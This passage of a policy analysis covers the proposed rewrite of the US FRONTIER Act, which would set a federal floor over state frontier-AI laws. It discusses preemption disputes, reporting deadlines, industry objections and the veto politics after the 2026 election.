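Neither event changed the position of the states, because a voluntary accord cannot override state laws or give relief to companies that wanted it. The accord may still have weakened the case for federal legislation among Republicans, who could now say that the government was getting access without a new regulator.

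### The election and Trahan's rewrite

The elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both the House and the Senate from January. Obernolte and Trahan's bill will expire with the old Congress, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The main Democratic objection in June was that the bill took power from the states, and the members who made that objection will now be in the majority.

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of her updated FRONTIER Act, with full text to follow, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. In the summary, "floor preemption" replaces the ban in section 9(b). The federal bill would override state laws that protect people less than it does but leave more protective ones in place, Broadband Breakfast reported. The 130 organisations had asked for this in June.

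Little would change from the July version for a company that faces no state law stricter than the federal minimum. The effect would vary among the states with frontier laws. The federal 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would override California's weaker 15-day deadline, though a company that met the federal deadline would also meet California's. New York's 72-hour deadline would match the federal rule. Illinois could keep requiring yearly audits of developers too small to be covered by the federal audit requirement.

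Other comparisons are harder. Suppose a state required developers to publish the full results of their biological weapons tests, while the federal law let them redact sensitive parts. The public would learn more about the risks under the state law, but so would anyone who wanted to use the results to build a weapon. Whether the state law is "more protective" depends on who is to be protected and from what. A state law could also be stricter on audits and laxer on deadlines, and then someone would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or one rule at a time.

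Trahan's proposal doesn't specify who would make these decisions. Courts would decide by default, one lawsuit at a time, and companies might wait years to learn which rules they had to follow. Congress could instead give the job to an agency. The federal law on electronic payments, which also sets a floor, lets the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau determine whether a state's law conflicts with it or protects consumers more. For the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would be the natural choice. But Trump had told that department to list "onerous" state AI laws, and his administration will run the department until January 2029. Democrats who want a floor would be unwise to let Commerce decide which state laws meet it.

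Congress could reduce uncertainty by adopting Anthropic's proposed rule of interpretation, under which courts would resolve doubtful cases in the states' favour. Companies would then know that a plausible state law would probably stand, which is worse for them than a ceiling but better than not knowing.

### What the industry would lose

The industry objects that a federal floor would not give it a single set of rules. Broadband Breakfast asked whether a floor would leave companies with "the same patchwork" they have now. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Obernolte's office had presented the July bill as a way to prevent that patchwork. With a floor, developers would be subject to federal audits and emergency orders and would still have to follow any stricter state laws. A company that supported the bill mainly for its preemption clause would then have little reason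 to support it.

This objection is right about the bargain but does little to show how costly the patchwork would be. The three frontier laws already overlap heavily, and a high federal floor would bring them closer still by replacing their weaker rules. The patchwork would become a serious problem only if states began to add demanding rules that differed from one another, which they might. Connecticut enacted a broad AI law, SB 5, in 2026, although CCIA had requested a veto and warned of "a fragmented regulatory environment".

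Trahan may also lose her Republican partner, Obernolte, because he looked for a Democratic sponsor to pass preemption, and the new version gives up most of it. A Democratic House could pass the bill without him, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so some Republicans there would have to agree.

### The veto and the defence bill

Any bill would then go to Trump. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push Congress towards lighter rules. Members of the new Congress want strict regulation, but the administration wants lighter regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, far more than Democrats won.

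Trump has several reasons to veto Trahan's rewrite. The White House framework opposed any new federal body that writes AI rules, and the July bill would create an under secretary to write them. The framework also called for an end to state regulation of AI development, which a federal floor would allow to continue. Trump said in November that he did not mind guardrails, so a veto is not certain. But he would be accepting new federal rules in exchange for very little preemption.

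Trump and the Democrats each need the other's help to get what they want most. Trump cannot override state laws without Congress, and Democrats cannot pass federal safety rules without either his signature or many Republican votes. If they fail to agree, the laws in California, New York and Illinois stay in force and other states can add their own. Most Democrats can accept that outcome, but it is bad for the companies that wanted a single standard, so Democrats have the stronger negotiating position. They would lose that advantage if the task force or the FTC persuaded courts to strike down the state laws before a deal was reached.

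Lieu said in June that the Democrats' own commission would propose a framework by the end of the year. That framework could differ a lot from Trahan's, since the commission's co-chairs had refused to treat her first draft as a starting point.

Republicans control both chambers until January, so the weeks after the election are their last chance to pass preemption on their own terms. The yearly defence bill would be the obvious place for it, as it was in 2025, but Broadband Breakfast's two previews of the preemption fight, published on 29 November, do not mention an attempt to add it. An attempt would again need Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats have even less reason to give way now that they are about to take over.
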